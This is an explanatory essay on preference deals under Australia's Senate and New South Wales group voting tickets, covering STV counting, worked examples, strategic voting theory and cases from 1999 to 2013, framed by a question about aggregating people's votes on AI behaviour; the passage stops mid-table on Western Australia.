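# Preference deals under Australia's group voting tickets and what they imply for aggregating votes on AI values

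## How group voting tickets worked and what it means to game a voting rule

A group voting ticket is a complete ranking of the candidates in an election that a party lodges in advance. Officials apply it to every ballot that marks only that party's box. Australians elected their Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, using these tickets from 1984 to 2013. Parties traded places in the rankings, and some candidates won seats with very few votes of their own. Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a Senate seat in Victoria in 2013 with 0.51 per cent of the vote, according to Muller (2018), *The new Senate voting system and the 2016 election*. Australia abolished the tickets for Senate elections in 2016, and Victoria, the last state to use them, did the same in 2026.

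AI developers and researchers have begun to ask many people how AI models should behave and to combine the answers with an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns rankings, votes or ratings into one result. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that the theory of voting should guide this work. They warned that developers cannot always take votes or ratings at face value, because people may misreport to get a better result. Which of the conditions that made the Australian deals worthwhile are also present when people vote on or rate AI behaviour?

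### The count

The Senate uses the single transferable vote (STV), a system for filling several seats at once in which each ballot is a ranking and votes pass on from candidates who have won or gone out. The candidate or party at the top of a ballot has that voter's first preference. A candidate is sure of a seat on reaching a certain number of votes, the quota, for which the Australian Electoral Commission's *How the Senate result is determined* gives this formula:

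quota = floor(valid ballots / (seats + 1)) + 1

"Floor" means any remainder is dropped. New South Wales had 4,376,143 valid ballots and six seats to fill in 2013, so the quota was 625,164, or about 14.3 per cent. This is the smallest whole number of votes that no more than six candidates can reach. Seven candidates would need 4,376,148 votes to reach it, five more than there were.

Officials first count each ballot for its first-preference candidate. Any candidate who reaches the quota is elected immediately, usually with more votes than needed. Because no particular ballots make up this surplus, officials transfer all of the winner's ballots at a reduced value, equal to the surplus divided by the number of ballots the winner holds. Suppose a candidate has 1,000,000 ballots and the quota is 600,000. The surplus is 400,000, so each ballot is transferred at 0.4 of a vote. If 900,000 of those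 ballots list the same candidate next, that candidate gains 360,000 votes.

If seats are still open once all surpluses have been passed on, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes. Each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next person on it who is still in the count. Officials then check again for anyone with a quota, pass on any new surplus, exclude the next lowest candidate, and so on. A ballot that ranks nobody still in the count is an exhausted vote and drops out. If enough ballots exhaust, there may not be a full quota left for the last seat. Section 273 of the *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* then gives that seat to whichever of the two remaining candidates has more votes, even if that is less than a quota.

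Each round excludes the candidate who holds the fewest votes at that point, including votes transferred from other candidates. A candidate who starts near the bottom can therefore survive many rounds if each exclusion brings in enough votes to avoid last place in the next. Muller describes this as a small party's route to a seat, in which it keeps collecting votes and is still in the count when the last major-party candidate is excluded.

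The lower places on a ballot count only after every candidate ranked above them has won or been eliminated. So a party can promise the places below its own candidates to another party without giving up any votes its own candidates could have used.

### How parties came to fill in the rankings

From 1934 a Senate voter had to number every candidate on the ballot paper. This was manageable while papers averaged fewer than 20 names, but in 1974 the New South Wales paper had 73, according to Green's lecture *Is It Time for a Fundamental Review of the Senate's Electoral System?* (2014). A numbering mistake could make the whole ballot invalid ("informal", in Australian usage). In 1983, 9.9 per cent of Senate ballots were invalid, against 2.1 per cent for the House of Representatives. An analysis commissioned by a parliamentary committee found that more than three quarters of the invalid Senate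 ballots from 1977 and 1983 were honest mistakes by voters whose intention was clear.

The obvious fix was to let voters stop numbering when they ran out of preferences. The new Labor government favoured this, and an earlier Labor government had tried to legislate for it in the 1970s, but the Coalition (the Liberal and National parties) and the Australian Democrats, a smaller party, opposed it. The Australian Electoral Office, which then ran elections, suggested the group voting ticket instead, and apparently invented it, according to *The final blow to group voting tickets* (2026), by the election analyst Ben Raue of The Tally Room. Voters who were content with a party's order could make a single mark, and their ballot would count, in the committee's words, "as if the elector had numbered every square in accordance with that list". Everyone else still had to number every square.

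Sources disagree about who backed the plan. The committee's chair told parliament that the Liberals had supported lists on condition that each ranked every candidate. The Proportional Representation Society of Australia, a reform group that detested the tickets, objects in its history *Group Voting Tickets* (2019) that the Coalition opposed the bill in both houses, while Labor and the Democrats supported it. Either way, the compromise kept a full ranking on every valid ballot and left most of the ranking to the parties.

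A committee of the Parliament of Australia reviewed the rules in *The Polling* (1986), after the first election with tickets. A group of candidates had 48 hours after nominations closed to lodge a ticket, and every member had to sign it. The group could lodge up to three different tickets, and officials then split its ballots equally among them. The Democrats lodged several in every state and territory in 1984, so a person who marked their box could not know which of the party's rankings the ballot would follow. A group with several tickets had to put its own candidates first on each, but a group with only one could in theory have ranked its own candidates last. The committee asked parliament to close this gap.

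Of the 54 groups that stood in 1984, 52 lodged tickets. Each polling booth was supposed to display a poster of the tickets so that voters could see which ranking they were adopting. The law required the order of tickets on the poster to be drawn by lot, so it did not match the order on the ballot paper, and voters had trouble connecting the two. At some booths the poster never went up, in at least one case because the presiding officer was afraid of having to answer questions about it.

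Shortly before that election, a Queensland candidate, Cyril McKenzie, had asked the High Court to strike down the tickets, arguing in part that people would be voting for parties rather than candidates. The court dismissed the case. The Chief Justice held that voters must choose individual senators, but that nothing in the constitution forbids them from using a ticket to do so.

The tickets succeeded in reducing invalid ballots. According to Green's figures, an average of 9.7 per cent of Senate ballots were invalid between 1974 and 1983, compared with 3.5 per cent afterwards. Around 95 per cent of voters, and 96.5 per cent in 2013, voted "above the line", meaning they used the party boxes above a thick line on the ballot paper. The share was lower in Tasmania (about 90 per cent) and the Australian Capital Territory (about 80 per cent), where people rank individual candidates in their local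 elections. Elsewhere, ranking individual candidates had become absurdly laborious. In New South Wales in 2013, it meant writing the numbers 1 to 110.

Nobody in 1983 seems to have thought the change was very important. Parties had always handed out how-to-vote cards, leaflets with a suggested ranking, and most voters copied them. Michael Maley, an electoral official who worked on the 1983 changes and whom Muller quotes at length, thinks everyone overlooked that a card only reaches voters if a party has people outside polling places to hand it over. Before 1984, only parties with members and money could steer their voters' lower preferences. With tickets, every group on the ballot paper had "a 'virtual' how-to-vote card", and it applied automatically to everyone who marked the group's box.

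Green makes a similar point in terms of trade. Large parties already mostly steered their voters' preferences and gained only slightly more control, while small parties gained blocks of votes they could trade, tied to a ranking of their choosing. A preference deal is an agreement between parties about where each will rank the other. Preference harvesting means winning a seat mainly by collecting other parties' ticket votes through a network of such deals. It is a method for micro-parties, which have too few first preferences to win a seat without other parties' votes.

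### A worked example

Take an invented election with three seats and 1,000 voters, all of whom mark a party box. The quota is floor(1,000 / 4) + 1 = 251. Two large parties, P and Q, run two candidates each. A middling party R and five micro-parties, a to e, run one candidate each. First preferences are:

P 390, Q 350, R 120, a 50, b 30, c 25, d 20, e 15.

P and Q each win a seat straight away. P has a surplus of 139 votes and Q one of 99, and these pass to each party's second candidate. One seat is left. Now suppose that party d has been busy before the election, and that every other party's ticket has d's candidate next, directly after the party's own people. The rest of the count goes like this:

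| Stage | P's second | Q's second | R | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After both surpluses | 139 | 99 | 120 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| e goes out | 139 | 99 | 120 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 35 | – |
| c goes out | 139 | 99 | 120 | 50 | 30 | – | 60 | – |
| b goes out | 139 | 99 | 120 | 50 | – | – | 90 | – |
| a goes out | 139 | 99 | 120 | – | – | – | 140 | – |
| Q's second goes out | 139 | – | 120 | – | – | – | 239 | – |
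| R goes out | 139 | – | – | – | – | – | 359 | – |

Party d takes the third seat with 2 per cent of first preferences. Six of the seven other parties had more.

The micro-parties needed votes from larger parties to manage this. All five together have 140 votes, a little over half a quota, which is enough to lift d above Q's second candidate and above R. The remaining 219 votes then come from those two as they are eliminated. A network of small parties therefore needs enough combined votes to pass the larger parties' leftovers, and a decent place on some of the larger parties' tickets. Full ranking helps them get that place, because a large party has to put the micro-parties somewhere and may well prefer an unknown to a serious rival.

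Suppose the same people cast the same first preferences under a rule where a mark for a party ranks only that party's own candidates. The ballots of e, d, c, b and a exhaust one after another, and so do those of Q's second candidate. That leaves P's second candidate on 139 and R on 120, so P wins the third seat with well under a quota.

d's win was also fragile. If six of b's voters choose e instead, b has 24 votes and e has 21, so d is now the smallest party with 20 and goes out first. Who gains depends on who comes next on the tickets. If all the parties had agreed to put e straight after d, e collects votes in much the same way and also finishes on 359, so the network still gets its seat, but e fills it. d also loses if, with the original votes, party a breaks its promise and its ticket favours R. d then gets stuck on 90 votes and goes out while P's second candidate, Q's second candidate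 and R are all still in the count.

This is why it makes sense for a micro-party to join a network even if it has no particular reason to think it will win. It gives up nothing and gains a chance at a seat. Green, who regards the practice as an abuse, calls it a lottery.

### Strategic voting and strategic nomination

"Gaming" a voting rule can mean several things, two of which have standard names. One is strategic voting, which means reporting a preference one does not hold in order to get a better result. Conitzer and Walsh give a small example in their handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among options a, b and c. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If voter 3 honestly puts c first, all three options tie and a wins, which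 is the result voter 3 likes least. If voter 3 puts b first, b wins. Conitzer and Walsh call this "manipulation" but do not mean the word as disapproval.

The same thing can happen under STV with several seats. In the version of the invented election where ballots rank only one party's candidates, imagine that twenty of Q's supporters add R after Q's two candidates, because they prefer R to P's second candidate. Their ballots reach R only as part of Q's surplus, at 99/350 of a vote each, so R gains about five votes and loses to P's second candidate by 139 to 125. If these twenty people put R first instead, Q still has 330 votes and keeps its seat, and R finishes ahead of P's second candidate by 140 to 139. Q had 99 more votes than it needed, so its supporters could use some of them elsewhere at full value if they knew the numbers and could organise themselves.

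Those conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to predict the totals quite closely and then get twenty people to act on the prediction. If a hundred act on it, Q falls short of a quota on first preferences.

Strategic nomination means adding candidates, parties or options to change the result, rather than misreporting preferences on a ballot. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52 per cent prefer the Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Everyone still votes honestly, but the 52 per cent split into 26 and 26, so the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that picks the option with the most first places.

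Australian parties knew how to game voting rules long before group voting tickets. Until 1940, the order of groups on the Senate ballot paper depended on candidates' initials. In 1937, Green reports, the New South Wales Labor Party nominated four people whose surnames began with A. It got the top position, which helped because some voters simply number down the page. Parliament replaced the formula with a draw.

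Under tickets, adding an option has the opposite effect from the one in the restaurant example. Adding a similar option normally hurts the existing one by splitting its vote. STV removes much of that harm, because when a small party is eliminated, its votes can transfer to a similar party. A ticket makes the transfer certain. The new party attracts some voters by its name or its position on the ballot paper, and all of their votes go where its organisers have chosen. In the invented election, e is the smallest party, with 15 votes. If e were not on the ballot paper, d would have the fewest votes and be eliminated first, unless some of e's voters turned to d. A friend of d who registered e would therefore have won d the seat, even though e never had to come close to winning.

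### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope for a rule that nobody could game. For strategic voting there is a famous negative result, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975. Take a voting rule with these properties:

- it accepts any ranking of the options from any voter;
- it always picks exactly one winner, with no element of chance;
- at least three options can win, each under some combination of ballots;
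- there is no dictator, meaning no voter whose favourite wins whatever everyone else reports.

Conitzer and Walsh explain that with three or more options and no limits on what people may prefer, a rule that always picks one winner is dictatorial, prevents some option from ever winning, or is open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in at least one situation, some voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In most elections, this is the only tolerable flaw of the three.

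With only two options, majority voting is safe, since nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. If the options lie along a single line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's ideal, then choosing the middle voter's favourite is also safe. Adding chance helps less than one might expect, because Gibbard showed in 1977 that a rule with a random element is safe only if it amounts to a lottery over two crude kinds of rule, those where at most one voter's ballot matters and those where at most two options can win. One example is to draw a ballot at random and choose that voter's favourite, which a parliament seems unlikely to adopt.

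The theorem applies to rules with one winner, so it covers the one-seat form of STV but does not directly cover a Senate count for six seats. The case of Q's twenty supporters shows that counts for several seats have the same weakness. The theorem also shows only that some voter could gain in some situation, not how often such situations arise or whether anyone would notice.

Some researchers suggest that a voter's ability to gain by lying about their preferences may not matter if it is hard enough to work out which lie to tell. For one-seat STV, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that it is "NP-hard" to decide whether a single voter can make a given candidate win, even if the voter knows every other ballot. Roughly, this means that no known method answers the question quickly in every case when there are many candidates.

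The proof offers little reassurance about group voting tickets, because it concerns a lone voter looking for the exact ballot that will get the result they want, in the hardest cases they might face. The organiser of a preference network doesn't need that precision. They can sign up as many partners as possible, get each to rank the others high, and leave to chance which of them wins.

The theorem also assumes that people fill in their own rankings. Under group voting tickets, a party official filled in the ranking for thousands of people at once. This is a delegated ranking, one that someone or something else completes on a person's behalf. Most of those voters sincerely liked the party whose box they marked. Legally, marking the box counted as agreeing to the party's order, but to know what they were agreeing to, voters would have had to find the ticket and then guess the order in which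 dozens of candidates would be eliminated. Green advised people who asked him about this not to bother with the tickets and to number the candidates themselves.

Green complains that the count treats each ballot as a list of candidates in the order the voter wants them elected. He suggests that by 2013 more than 90 per cent of ballots may have carried a tactical order instead. In the invented election, all 1,000 voters marked the party they liked best, but the third seat depended on what a few party officials had agreed before anyone voted.

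## Early preference deals: 1984, New South Wales in 1999 and Victoria in 2004

The 1984 Senate election was the first with group voting tickets. Peter Garrett, the singer of the rock band Midnight Oil, stood in New South Wales for the Nuclear Disarmament Party. Labor and the Coalition, the two sides that compete for government in Australia, both placed him low on their tickets, and he lost. Twenty years later, Green wrote in a newspaper article quoted by Muller that the two "saw common purpose" in keeping him out.

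The invented election with three seats shows how this can work. In this version, the first preferences are the same but the micro-parties have no network. Parties a and d rank R next, b ranks Q's second candidate next, and c and e rank P's second candidate next. After all five are eliminated, R leads the contest for the last seat with 190 votes, ahead of P's second candidate on 179 and Q's on 129. Q's second candidate is eliminated next, and the 129 votes go to whichever of R and P is higher on Q's ticket. If Q has listed R first, R wins with 319 votes. If Q has listed P first, P's second candidate wins with 308. The order doesn't affect Q's own result, because these votes transfer only after its second candidate is out.

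Blocking a candidate this way requires no new parties and hardly any forecasting. The large parties don't even need to make a deal if each prefers the other to a newcomer.

Without tickets, a large party had much less influence over who won the last seat. New South Wales also uses STV for its upper house, the Legislative Council, and had not yet adopted tickets at the 1984 state election. According to Green (2003), in *Prospects for the 2003 Legislative Council Election*, that count ended with three candidates competing for one seat: a Coalition candidate with 0.79 of a quota, a Democrat with 0.57 and a Labor candidate with 0.52. The Labor candidate was eliminated. Labor's how-to-vote card had listed only ten candidates, the legal minimum, so 89.6 per cent of those votes exhausted and the Coalition won the seat with 0.82 of a quota. Green thinks the Democrat would most probably have won if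 tickets had been in use.

The state brought in tickets in 1988 so that the major parties could control their preferences at the end of the count.

### New South Wales, 1999: harvesting through new parties

A referendum in 1991 increased the number of council seats filled at each election from 15 to 21, which cut the quota from 6.25 to 4.55 per cent. At the first election under the lower quota, in 1995, a party called A Better Future for Our Children won a seat with 1.3 per cent of first preferences. The ballot paper grew from 28 groups and 99 candidates that year to 81 groups (counting the column for ungrouped candidates) and 264 candidates in 1999. The 1999 paper measured about a metre by 70 centimetres, and people called it the tablecloth. Officials had to widen the voting booths and hire larger forklifts, trucks and planes to move the paper.

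Registering a party took only 200 members, a constitution and a name of no more than six words. Green reports that many of the new parties seemed to share members, and that some membership lists looked like names from petition drives. The Poll Bludger, an election website, says many of the groups existed to gather preferences for "electoral entrepreneurs", and suggests the Three Day Weekend Party may have been one of them. That party won 12,003 votes, more than the Four Wheel Drive Party or the Animal Liberation Party.

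The best known of these entrepreneurs was Glenn Druery. In The Citizen's *Lessons in strategy and the art of the deal* (2019), Druery says he got his start on talk radio in 1996, while protesting against the closure of local trails. Put on the spot, he says, he made up a rally for that Sunday, and 2,500 people came. Malcolm Jones of the 4WD Association offered money, people and resources. Before the 1999 election, Druery began holding meetings of minor parties, and he says more than fifty sent representatives. The New Daily's *What comes next for Australia's 'preference whisperer'?* (2013) explains that the idea was for tiny parties to rank one another high and their large rivals low. Druery says the term "preference harvesting" dates from that election.

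Jones won a seat for the Outdoor Recreation Party. The party had 7,264 first preferences, or 0.20 per cent, according to Green's *New South Wales Legislative Council Elections 1999* (2000), and 29 groups had more. Counting only ticket votes, it had 0.19 per cent, or 0.042 of a quota. Jones needed 161,717 votes. Almost 95 per cent of them came from the tickets of 21 other parties. The largest share, 15 per cent, came from the Gun Owners and Sporting Hunters.

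Some votes passed through several parties before reaching a winner. The No Privatisation People's Party lodged two tickets, and its 1,834 ticket votes were split equally between them. When the party's last candidate was eliminated, both halves moved to A Fair Go For Families. When that party was eliminated too, 917 votes passed to Jones. The other 917 went to the Earthsave party and then to Peter Breen of Reform the Legal System, who also won a seat.

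In New South Wales, a valid ballot needed only 15 preferences rather than a full ranking. Half of the people who numbered candidates themselves gave 15 or fewer, while the average ticket vote carried 125. Micro-parties wrote long rankings because they wanted their votes to stay in the count, so harvesting didn't depend on a law forcing parties to rank everyone.

To see whether their voters wanted those votes to go to Jones, Green compared the tickets with data on every ballot that ranked individual candidates. He checked which of twelve candidates each ballot ranked highest. The twelve were mostly winners or the last remaining candidates of larger parties. For each of the six parties below, voters most often ranked the Greens highest of the twelve.

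| Party | Ticket votes in Jones's quota | Jones's place on the ticket | Own rankings that reached the Greens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana Smokers Rights | 14,791 | 8th | 41.0% |
| Gay and Lesbian | 9,196 | 6th | 33.2% |
| Animal Liberation | 7,499 | 11th | 44.3% |
| Wilderness | 5,839 | 5th | 51.2% |
| Marine Environment Conservation | 5,601 | 8th | 58.9% |
| Women's Party/Save the Forests | 4,432 | 7th | 47.7% |

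These six parties gave Jones 29 per cent of his quota. Green Left's *NSW Greens still backing undemocratic election changes* quotes a post in which Jamie Parker, a Greens convener, described the Outdoor Recreation Party as "anti-environment right wingers". Parker was a political opponent, and the small minority of these parties' supporters who ranked candidates themselves may have been better informed than the rest. Still, it is hard to believe that most people who marked the Wilderness Party's box hoped to elect Jones. Green concludes that party names had become a tool for deceiving voters.

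Voters could have found this out in advance. Three days before the vote, Boyle (1999), in *NSW elections*, warned readers of the left-wing paper Green Left that five of these six parties, along with Earthsave, were sending votes to Druery. The warning named Druery rather than Jones because Druery was himself a candidate, for a group called Republic 2001/People First. Several tickets, including those of the Wilderness Party and the Gay and Lesbian Party, ranked him above Jones. But Druery's group won only 0.09 per cent of first preferences, and he was eliminated before Jones reached a quota. His own ticket listed Jones directly after its fifteen candidates. About a quarter of Jones's quota came from other parties' tickets that had ranked Druery above him.

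Druery also claims credit for the election of Breen and of Peter Wong of the Unity party, each with about 1 per cent of the vote. But Labor also helped elect Wong. Its ticket ranked Unity ahead of the Greens and the Democrats, and its leftover votes became part of Wong's quota. Few of the Labor voters who ranked candidates themselves used that order, and most ranked the Greens or the Democrats next after Labor.

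### The remedy and the 2003 ballot paper

Before the next election the state changed the rules for parties and for ballots. To register, a party now needed 750 members, none of whom could count towards another party, and had to pay a $2,000 fee. It also had to complete its registration a year before the election. A mark in a party's box now ranked only that party's own candidates. Voters who also wanted to rank other parties' candidates could number several boxes in the order they chose.

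A group also needed at least 15 candidates to get a box, mainly because the state constitution required 15 preferences on a valid ballot, and changing that would have taken a referendum. If a box could rank only one party's candidates, the party had to have 15 of them. The rule also made standing more expensive, so it can look like a device for keeping small parties out.

Green (2020) records in *Supplementary Submission to the NSW Electoral Matters Committee* that the 2003 ballot paper had 16 columns: 14 for parties, one for an unnamed group and one for ungrouped candidates. It was narrower than the tablecloth but still had at least 225 names, since each of the 15 groups had to have at least 15 candidates. In 2019 there were 346 candidates, and Green described the ballot paper as the largest at any Australian election. So the reform removed most of the groups without shortening the list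 of names.

Preference deals through tickets were over, but few voters seem to have used their new freedom to number several boxes. NSW Parliament's *New South Wales Legislative Council Elections* reports that in 2003 between 80 and 90 per cent of votes exhausted instead of moving from one group to another, and that preferences had no effect on who won. This is much like the version of the invented election where ballots rank only one party's candidates.

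Vote splitting also came back. In 1999, Pauline Hanson's right-wing party One Nation had won 6.3 per cent, or 1.4 quotas, enough for one seat. Its remaining 0.4 of a quota was more than Jones, Wong or Breen started with, but other parties' preferences kept it from winning a second. Hanson then fell out with the party's one elected member, and in 2003 she stood separately. Green (2003) explains in *2003 New South Wales Election* that she split the far-right vote, and neither she nor One Nation won a seat. Under the tickets, the two could have sent each other their votes.

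### Victoria, 2004: a deal that misfired

The Senate kept its tickets, and in 2004 Labor used one in Victoria to try to save its third candidate, Jacinta Collins. Six seats were up for election, and the quota was 428,085 votes. The Coalition had enough votes for three seats and Labor had enough for two, which effectively left Collins with Labor's remaining 226,000 or so. The Greens had about 264,000. Collins needed votes from other parties' candidates to win the last seat.

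Labor turned to three socially conservative parties: Family First, the Democratic Labor Party and the Christian Democrats. They agreed to rank Collins ahead of the Coalition. In return Labor ranked them ahead of the Greens, which it did not do in most other states.

Labor thought the preferences it was offering were worthless, because the lower places on its ticket would matter only if Collins was eliminated. None of the three parties had even 2 per cent of first preferences, so Labor expected them to be eliminated well before her and their votes to pass to her.

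But Family First had a good place on other tickets too. The Coalition ranked it ahead of Labor and the Greens, and so did the Democrats. Its lead candidate, Steve Fielding, had 1.85 per cent of the vote, according to Muller, and the party as a whole slightly more. Here is roughly what Fielding could collect before Labor's ticket came into play:

| Source | Votes |
|---|---|
| Family First | 56,376 |
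| Democratic Labor Party | 58,042 |
| Australian Democrats | 55,867 |
| liberals for forests | 55,170 |
| Coalition votes left over after three seats | 37,190 |
| One Nation | 21,532 |
| Aged and Disability Pensioners | 17,401 |
| Christian Democrats | 10,239 |
| Total | 311,817 |

The total is a little too high because it assumes that every voter for these parties used the ticket. Even allowing for that, Fielding was well ahead of Collins. She was eliminated, most of her votes went to Fielding as Labor had promised, and he passed the quota comfortably. If Labor had ranked the Greens next, their combined votes would have come to about 490,000, and the Greens' David Risstrom would have won the seat.

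Labor could read the other parties' tickets only after they were lodged, and by then its own was fixed too. It also had to guess how many votes each party would get. Four of the parties in the table finished within 3,000 first preferences of one another, so forecasting which of them would outlast the rest would have been difficult. Labor could more easily have seen the danger of promising its votes to a party that was also collecting promises from nearly everyone else. If two of the three largest contributors to Fielding's total had ranked the Greens above him, he would have dropped behind Collins, and his votes would have gone to her as Labor had planned.

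The Greens senator Bob Brown called Fielding's election a "perverse result" and "outrageous". In December 2004 he introduced the Voter's Choice (Preference Allocation) Bill, which would have made voters number every party box themselves, but Parliament did not pass it. New South Wales, by contrast, had let voters stop after one box. Brown's bill might well have changed the result in Victoria. Labor supporters would have had to choose between the Greens and Family First, and the New South Wales ballots from 1999 suggest that many would have picked the Greens. Parties could still have used how-to-vote cards, though, and Labor had plenty of people to hand them out.

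### How the three uses differ

Only the harvesting in New South Wales relied on new parties with attractive names. Stricter registration makes that harder, but it would not have helped Garrett, who lost to parties that had existed for decades, or stopped Labor from ranking Family First above the Greens. The cases also differ in how much their organisers had to know. To block Garrett, Labor and the Coalition only had to rank him low. Druery's network could win a seat without anyone knowing beforehand which member would fill it. In 2004 Labor wanted a particular candidate to win the seat, so its plan depended on the order in which candidates were excluded, which it predicted wrongly. All three cases relied on a party's power to rank other parties on its voters' behalf.

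## The 2013 Senate election: seats won with 0.5 and 0.2 per cent of first preferences

Preference harvesting came late to the Senate because the Senate quota, about three times the one for the New South Wales council, looked too high. But registering a party was easier for a federal election than for a New South Wales one. A federal party needed 500 members and $500, and didn't have to wait a year before standing. In January 2013 the prime minister announced an election for September, which gave organisers a date to work towards. Green reports that the number of registered parties rose by half between January and August.

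In *Interim report on the inquiry into the conduct of the 2013 Federal Election* (2014), the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters compares the ballot papers with those of 2010. The number of groups rose from 32 to 44 in New South Wales, from 10 to 23 in Tasmania and from 4 to 13 in the Australian Capital Territory. The New South Wales paper was a metre wide, the widest that could be printed, so the type had to be smaller. The electoral commission gave voters plastic magnifying sheets.

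### Ricky Muir's count in Victoria

Victoria had 39 groups and a quota of 483,076 votes. The Motoring Enthusiast Party had 17,122 first preferences, or 0.035 of a quota, and twelve groups had more. The Coalition and Labor won two seats each straight away. After their surplus votes were transferred, the Coalition's third candidate, Senator Helen Kroger, had 389,747 votes (0.81 of a quota), Janet Rice of the Greens had 364,357 (0.75) and Labor's third candidate, Mehmet Tillem, had 129,460 (0.27).

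The Australian Electoral Commission's *Result of the Transfer and Distribution of Preferences* for Victoria gives every candidate's total at each stage. Through the first 163 counts Muir gained only 107 votes. These are the exclusions that then carried him to a quota, leaving out a few small gains in between:

| Party excluded | Its first preferences | Votes passed to Muir | Muir's total |
|---|---|---|---|
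| Bank Reform | 1,828 | 1,737 | 18,927 |
| Fishing and Lifestyle | 16,186 | 15,909 | 34,903 |
| Help End Marijuana Prohibition (HEMP) | 20,084 | 19,104 | 54,040 |
| Shooters and Fishers | 28,220 | 27,497 | 81,537 |
| Animal Justice | 25,470 | 9,254 | 90,791 |
| Rise Up Australia | 31,000 | 2,958 | 93,749 |
| Family First | 51,658 | 50,160 | 144,178 |
| Australian Democrats | 10,877 | 4,454 | 148,632 |
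| Democratic Labour Party | 23,883 | 36,160 | 184,792 |
| Palmer United | 123,889 | 161,252 | 346,534 |
| Sex Party | 63,883 | 143,118 | 489,652 |

Muir came closest to exclusion early in the count. He had 18,994 votes when officials excluded the Fishing and Lifestyle candidate, who had 16,404. Of the remaining candidates, only the Australian Christians, with 16,683, had fewer votes than Muir. Without the Fishing and Lifestyle votes, he would have been excluded straight after the Christians.

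Tillem's exclusion gave Rice a quota and the fifth seat. That left four candidates for the sixth: Kroger on 413,668, Fiona Patten of the Sex Party on 201,134, Muir on 185,282 and the candidate of Palmer United, the party of the mining businessman Clive Palmer, on 165,092. The Palmer United candidate was excluded first, and nearly all of those votes went to Muir. Patten was excluded next, and enough of her votes went to Muir to give him the seat. Kroger finished on 437,894. She had gained about 48,000 votes since the first surpluses were distributed, while Muir had gained about 472,000.

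Green's 2013 blog post, *The Preference Deals behind the Strange Election of Ricky Muir and Wayne Dropulich*, counts 25 parties whose preferences helped Muir. Nine of them had polled more votes than his own party, and the only other parties ahead of it were the Coalition, Labor and the Greens.

The sizes of the transfers show that many votes reached Muir indirectly. About 5,700 votes for Senator Online, a party that wanted internet voting on parliamentary bills, went first to Bullet Train for Australia, then to Animal Justice and then to Muir. Animal Justice's own ticket votes, about 24,000, went through the Democrats and the Sex Party instead and reached him at the last exclusion, by which time he already had the votes of the Shooters and Fishers.

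### The Minor Party Alliance

Glenn Druery, who organised the New South Wales network in 1999, had brought many of these parties together in the Minor Party Alliance. The alliance had over 30 members, and Bob Day of Family First took part in it, according to WordDisk's *Results of the 2013 Australian federal election (Senate)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Day won a seat in South Australia with 3.8 per cent.

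Participants disagree about what members owed each other. Greg Barns, a former adviser to the WikiLeaks Party, recalled Druery telling a first meeting of 20 or 30 people something like "One of you and your party will be elected." David Leyonhjelm of the Liberal Democrats, who won a seat in New South Wales, told the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters that Druery encouraged members to set aside their policy differences and swap preferences, and that a few did. Druery said that he never told anyone how to rank, and that each party chose between a "philosophical" approach, favouring groups that shared its views, and a "pragmatic" one, doing whatever it took to win. Graham Askey of the HEMP party said the only rule was that members had to negotiate with anyone else in the room.

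The tickets fit Askey's version better than a strict pact. The Poll Bludger's *Senate tickets unravelled* reduces each ticket to the parties its author thought had a chance. On that reduced list for Victoria, eight small parties, including Muir's, put the Coalition, Labor and the Greens in the last three places. But the Sex Party and the WikiLeaks Party both ranked all three above Family First, and Family First put the Sex Party last. Muir collected votes from all of these parties because each had put his party somewhere above Kroger.

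Putting the large parties last made sense because a vote that reaches a large party's leading remaining candidate usually stays there. A vote that goes to another micro-party can move again when that party's candidate is excluded, and may still help a member of the alliance. After the surpluses, Kroger was about 93,000 votes short of a quota. The small parties and independents had 560,401 first preferences, so one in six of those votes would have been enough for her to keep her seat.

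Members could accept that only one of them would win because, as in the invented election, joining gave them a chance at a seat without losing them any votes. In his submission, Michael Maley, the former electoral official, compared this to buying a lottery ticket, with the nomination deposit as the price and six years in the Senate as first prize. A small party could also benefit without winning a seat. Askey pointed out that it could give its preferences to whichever parliamentary party made the best promise on its issue, or use the negotiations to press its cause on other parties.

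Druery told the committee that members paid him no fee for advice. They did pay for some services, such as tutorials on how preferences work, and two parties paid him to negotiate for them.

Deals could also fail before anyone voted. Robbie Swan of the Sex Party said his party had spent three months negotiating with Leyonhjelm over Victoria and New South Wales. The deal covered the Liberal Democrats and three other parties that Swan said Leyonhjelm controlled. But these parties' Victorian tickets were never lodged, so they had no box above the line. The Liberal Democrats got 363 first preferences in Victoria. In New South Wales they got 9.5 per cent, helped by being first on the ballot paper and by voters who mistook them for the Liberals.

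Swan suspected that Leyonhjelm had missed the deadline on purpose, though a newspaper headline cited by the committee blamed a faulty fax machine. Swan also thought that with the tickets in place, Patten would probably have won instead of Muir. This can't be checked because nobody knows how many votes the Liberal Democrats would have taken in Victoria, or from which parties.

Both men said openly that it was easy to create parties to feed votes to another. Leyonhjelm said the Outdoor Recreation Party's preferences went straight to the Liberal Democrats, and that with more time and energy he would set up 20 such parties, one against tobacco taxes, one against the tax on alcopops and so on. Druery said he had set up no front parties since 1999, but that someone could recruit 500 members within weeks using a Facebook page, some emotive pictures and about $20 a day in advertising. He recommended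 raising the minimum membership to 1,500.

### Western Australia: fourteen votes, then twelve

Wayne Dropulich of the Australian Sports Party had 0.2 per cent of first preferences, which put his party 21st out of 27. Green found that 20 parties helped him towards a quota, and that 15 of them had polled more than his own. Dropulich was second last three times during the count. Each time, officials excluded the candidate below him, and that candidate's ticket votes kept him in the count.

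The Poll Bludger's *WA election 2013* explains that the first four seats were never in doubt, with three going to the Liberals and one to Labor. The last two, and his chance of winning one of them, depended on whether the Shooters and Fishers or the Australian Christians went out first, at the fiftieth exclusion.

| Count | Party excluded | Margin | Winners of the last two seats |
|---|---|---|---|
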